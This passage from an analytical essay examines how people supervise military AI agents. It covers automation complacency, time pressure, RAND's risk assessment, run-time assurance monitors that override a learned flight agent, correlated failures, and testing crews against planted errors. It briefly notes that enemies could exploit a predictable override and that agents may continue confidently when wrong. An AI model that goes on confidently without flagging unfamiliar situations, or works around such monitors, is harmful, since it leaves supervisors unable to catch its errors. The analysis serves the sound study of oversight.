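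People can over-trust a machine without being careless. Jatho and Kroll imagine a target recogniser that is right 98% of the time and a gunner who is right 88% of the time. If the gunner only has to decide whether a vehicle is hostile, and her mistakes are independent of the machine's, they will disagree about 13.5% of the time. The machine will be right in 87% of those cases, so she has good reason to defer to it.

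Now suppose snow cuts the recogniser's accuracy to 60% and leaves hers unchanged. When they disagree, she is right 83% of the time. Deferring to the recogniser is now a bad habit, but she has to realise this during a fight, perhaps after months in which it was nearly always right.

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This can happen if attention falls enough to outweigh the drop in errors. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors, 2% of its decisions are uncorrected errors. If a better version is wrong 3% of the time but the supervisor catches only 20% of the errors, the share rises to 2.4%. If the supervisor still catches half of them, it falls to 1.5%. Developers therefore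 need to measure how much attention falls as the system improves.

Time pressure makes checking harder. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour get about 1,760 feet closer every second. In the five seconds a supervisor might need to understand what has gone wrong, the gap shrinks by 8,800 feet, far more than the range of the simulated gun in AlphaDogfight. Scharre expects drone swarms to create a similar problem on a larger scale, with too many decisions for people to supervise effectively.

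It is hardest for a person to take over when the agent can't handle a situation, since that situation is probably difficult for a human too. Automation also gives people less practice at doing the task themselves. Jatho and Kroll count the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 among the failures of human-machine teams. The autopilot had been flying the airliner normally until ice blocked the speed sensors. It then disconnected, and the crew lost control of the aircraft.

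That autopilot at least signalled that it was giving up control. In an opinion piece for CEPA, a think tank, the consultants Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish warn that AI in an unfamiliar situation may either freeze or carry on without detecting that anything is unusual. A supervisor can see that a vehicle has frozen, but an agent that carries on with high confidence gives her no reason to intervene, and jamming may cut her link to it at the same time.

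Supervision can work well when the supervisor has time and a clear task. The safety pilots aboard the X-62A had little to do except watch the agent and take over if necessary. An operator watching ten distant drones while under fire is in a much worse position to supervise, even if both are considered in control under the rules.

### Narrower use and automatic override

In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) of the research organisation RAND examined one of the broadest possible uses of learned agents, helping a commander run a large military operation. They considered technical failures that could ruin a mission and the difficulty of integrating the technology into the armed forces. In published research, they found many solutions to single problems but none that dealt with all the problems a broad military system would probably have.

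They found that the Pentagon would struggle to hire and keep specialists, and might not be able to supply enough training data for a broad system. Larger tasks also make it harder to build the simulator and define what the agent should learn. People are likely to distrust an agent that handles a process too large for them to evaluate. This limit is serious because agents could offer the greatest advantage over existing staffs in these processes.

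Bunch and colleagues advise the Pentagon to train and retain specialists, collect better data, and find out where reinforcement learning beats existing technology. They also recommend starting with small problems and using the lessons to prepare for broader systems. Some language-model agents have since learned unfamiliar puzzles from little experience, so the concern about data may apply less to them. The advice on staffing still looks sound, since the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026.

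A narrower task reduces the number of conditions that need testing, and it can limit the harm when a weapon fails anyway. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it meets. On average, it makes 0.02 wrong attacks in an area where it meets two such vehicles, but five if it searches a whole district and meets 500, even though its recogniser is equally good in both cases.

Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. A timer can end an attack without any information from outside the weapon. A boundary on a map requires accurate navigation, which jamming can disrupt. A rule that the weapon may attack only tanks depends on the recogniser, so it offers little protection when the recogniser is wrong.

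The directive's exemption for supervised local defence follows similar reasoning, since it covers defence against attacks on a known place, such as a ship or a base. But Patriot batteries in automatic mode probably fit that description, and two of their targets in 2003 were friendly aircraft. Limiting a weapon to a narrow task doesn't make it safe if it can mistake a friend for a threat.

Another safeguard, called run-time assurance, uses a simple controller that engineers can verify mathematically to override the learned agent before it does something dangerous. At every step, a monitor checks whether the simple controller could still rescue the aircraft if the agent's next command went ahead. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over.

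Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet. It is descending at a speed *v* and can accelerate upwards at a rate *a*, and the monitor checks it every *t* seconds. Ignoring any speed gained before the next check, the monitor must take over at an altitude of about:

*1,000 + vt + v²/(2a)*

For an aircraft descending at 500 feet per second, with an upward acceleration of 125 feet per second squared and ten checks per second, this comes to 2,050 feet. The calculation doesn't depend on how the agent was trained or what it is trying to do. Such an override could have stopped early versions of Heron's agent from flying through the hard deck.

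The guarantee depends on accurate measurements and an accurate model of the aircraft. If the altimeter is wrong, or a damaged wing halves the available acceleration, the simple controller will act too late. It may also interrupt a low manoeuvre that would have won the fight, and an enemy who knows the threshold could exploit the predictable climb.

An override works best for dangers that engineers can write as a formula, such as hitting the ground or leaving a permitted area. They have no such formula for whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher. Run-time assurance can therefore keep a brittle agent from crashing or straying, but it can't make the agent choose the right target.

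### How much brittleness to accept

Missy Cummings and Jon Lindsay both give reasons to doubt that machine learning suits war. Cummings blames brittleness on training data with too little variety. Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds because businesses have plentiful data, many chances to train and stable rules, while war is rare, confusing and lawless. He expects armed forces to use AI mostly where their work is already orderly, and to need more procedures and staff to support it.

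The war in Ukraine weakens part of Lindsay's argument, since thousands of drone flights can produce a great deal of data. But those data don't include countermeasures the enemy hasn't used yet. The argument is therefore strongest for weapons that must face an adapting enemy and weakest for jobs such as scheduling maintenance.

Scharre agrees that military AI can be untrustworthy but wants the United States to adopt it faster. He led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012 (Scharre, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). He blames slow adoption on bureaucracy, purchasing procedures and military culture rather than on ethics or policy, and says that methods for checking AI systems need to catch up. His practical argument for checks is that after the Patriot missile system's second accident, the military effectively took it out of use for the rest of the invasion of Iraq, so the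 loss of trust also deprived troops of a weapon.

Others would accept some brittleness because people make mistakes and rivals won't wait. General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, said he couldn't imagine a well-trained recognition system doing worse than a gunner who had to identify 90% of vehicles on flash cards. Jatho and Kroll object that flash cards leave out the dirt, damaged equipment and deception of a battlefield. But Murray left the final decision to the gunner, and comparing a machine with the people it would assist is fairer than demanding perfection.

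Delaying an agent can also do harm. Suppose 30% of attacking drones get past a base's current defences, and a new agent would let through 10% of familiar drones and 50% of unfamiliar ones. The agent would improve the defence as long as fewer than half the attacking drones were unfamiliar, and in that case rejecting it because it is brittle could lead to more deaths. But this calculation leaves out friendly aircraft that the agent might shoot down, and it assumes that the base can't keep its old defences as a backup.

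Average error rates also don't show that copies of a program are more likely than people to fail together. If 100 gunners each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a situation, about ten will get it wrong. If 100 weapons share one agent that misjudges 5% of situations, an average of five will get it wrong, but in one situation out of 20 all 100 may fail together. A commander can usually recover more easily from ten scattered mistakes than from all 100 weapons failing at once, so a lower average isn't enough to justify replacing the gunners.

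Pfaff argues that the military should judge the whole system of people, software and procedures instead of the model alone. He accepts ordinary reliability tests for software that recognises targets, since someone can check whether a vehicle was a tank. These tests are less useful for software that plans, because even the best available plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck. He would ask whether staff working with the software notice relevant changes, explain them plausibly and revise their decisions in time.

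This is a sensible standard for a headquarters, but commanders would apply much of it during operations, so it helps less in deciding whether to field a system. Pfaff also compares trust in such a system to the success of predators, which survive without catching everything they chase. The comparison fits weapons poorly, because a weapon that hits the wrong target may kill civilians, which is a far more serious failure than a missed meal.

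Jatho and Kroll likewise want people and machines tested together, which a military can do before fielding. Testers could give a crew realistic missions, secretly include situations in which the agent is wrong, and count how many errors the crew catches in time. This would measure how well the crew supervises the agent instead of assuming that supervision works. It would need many trials, because even a crew that caught all 15 planted errors could still be missing up to about 18% of such errors.
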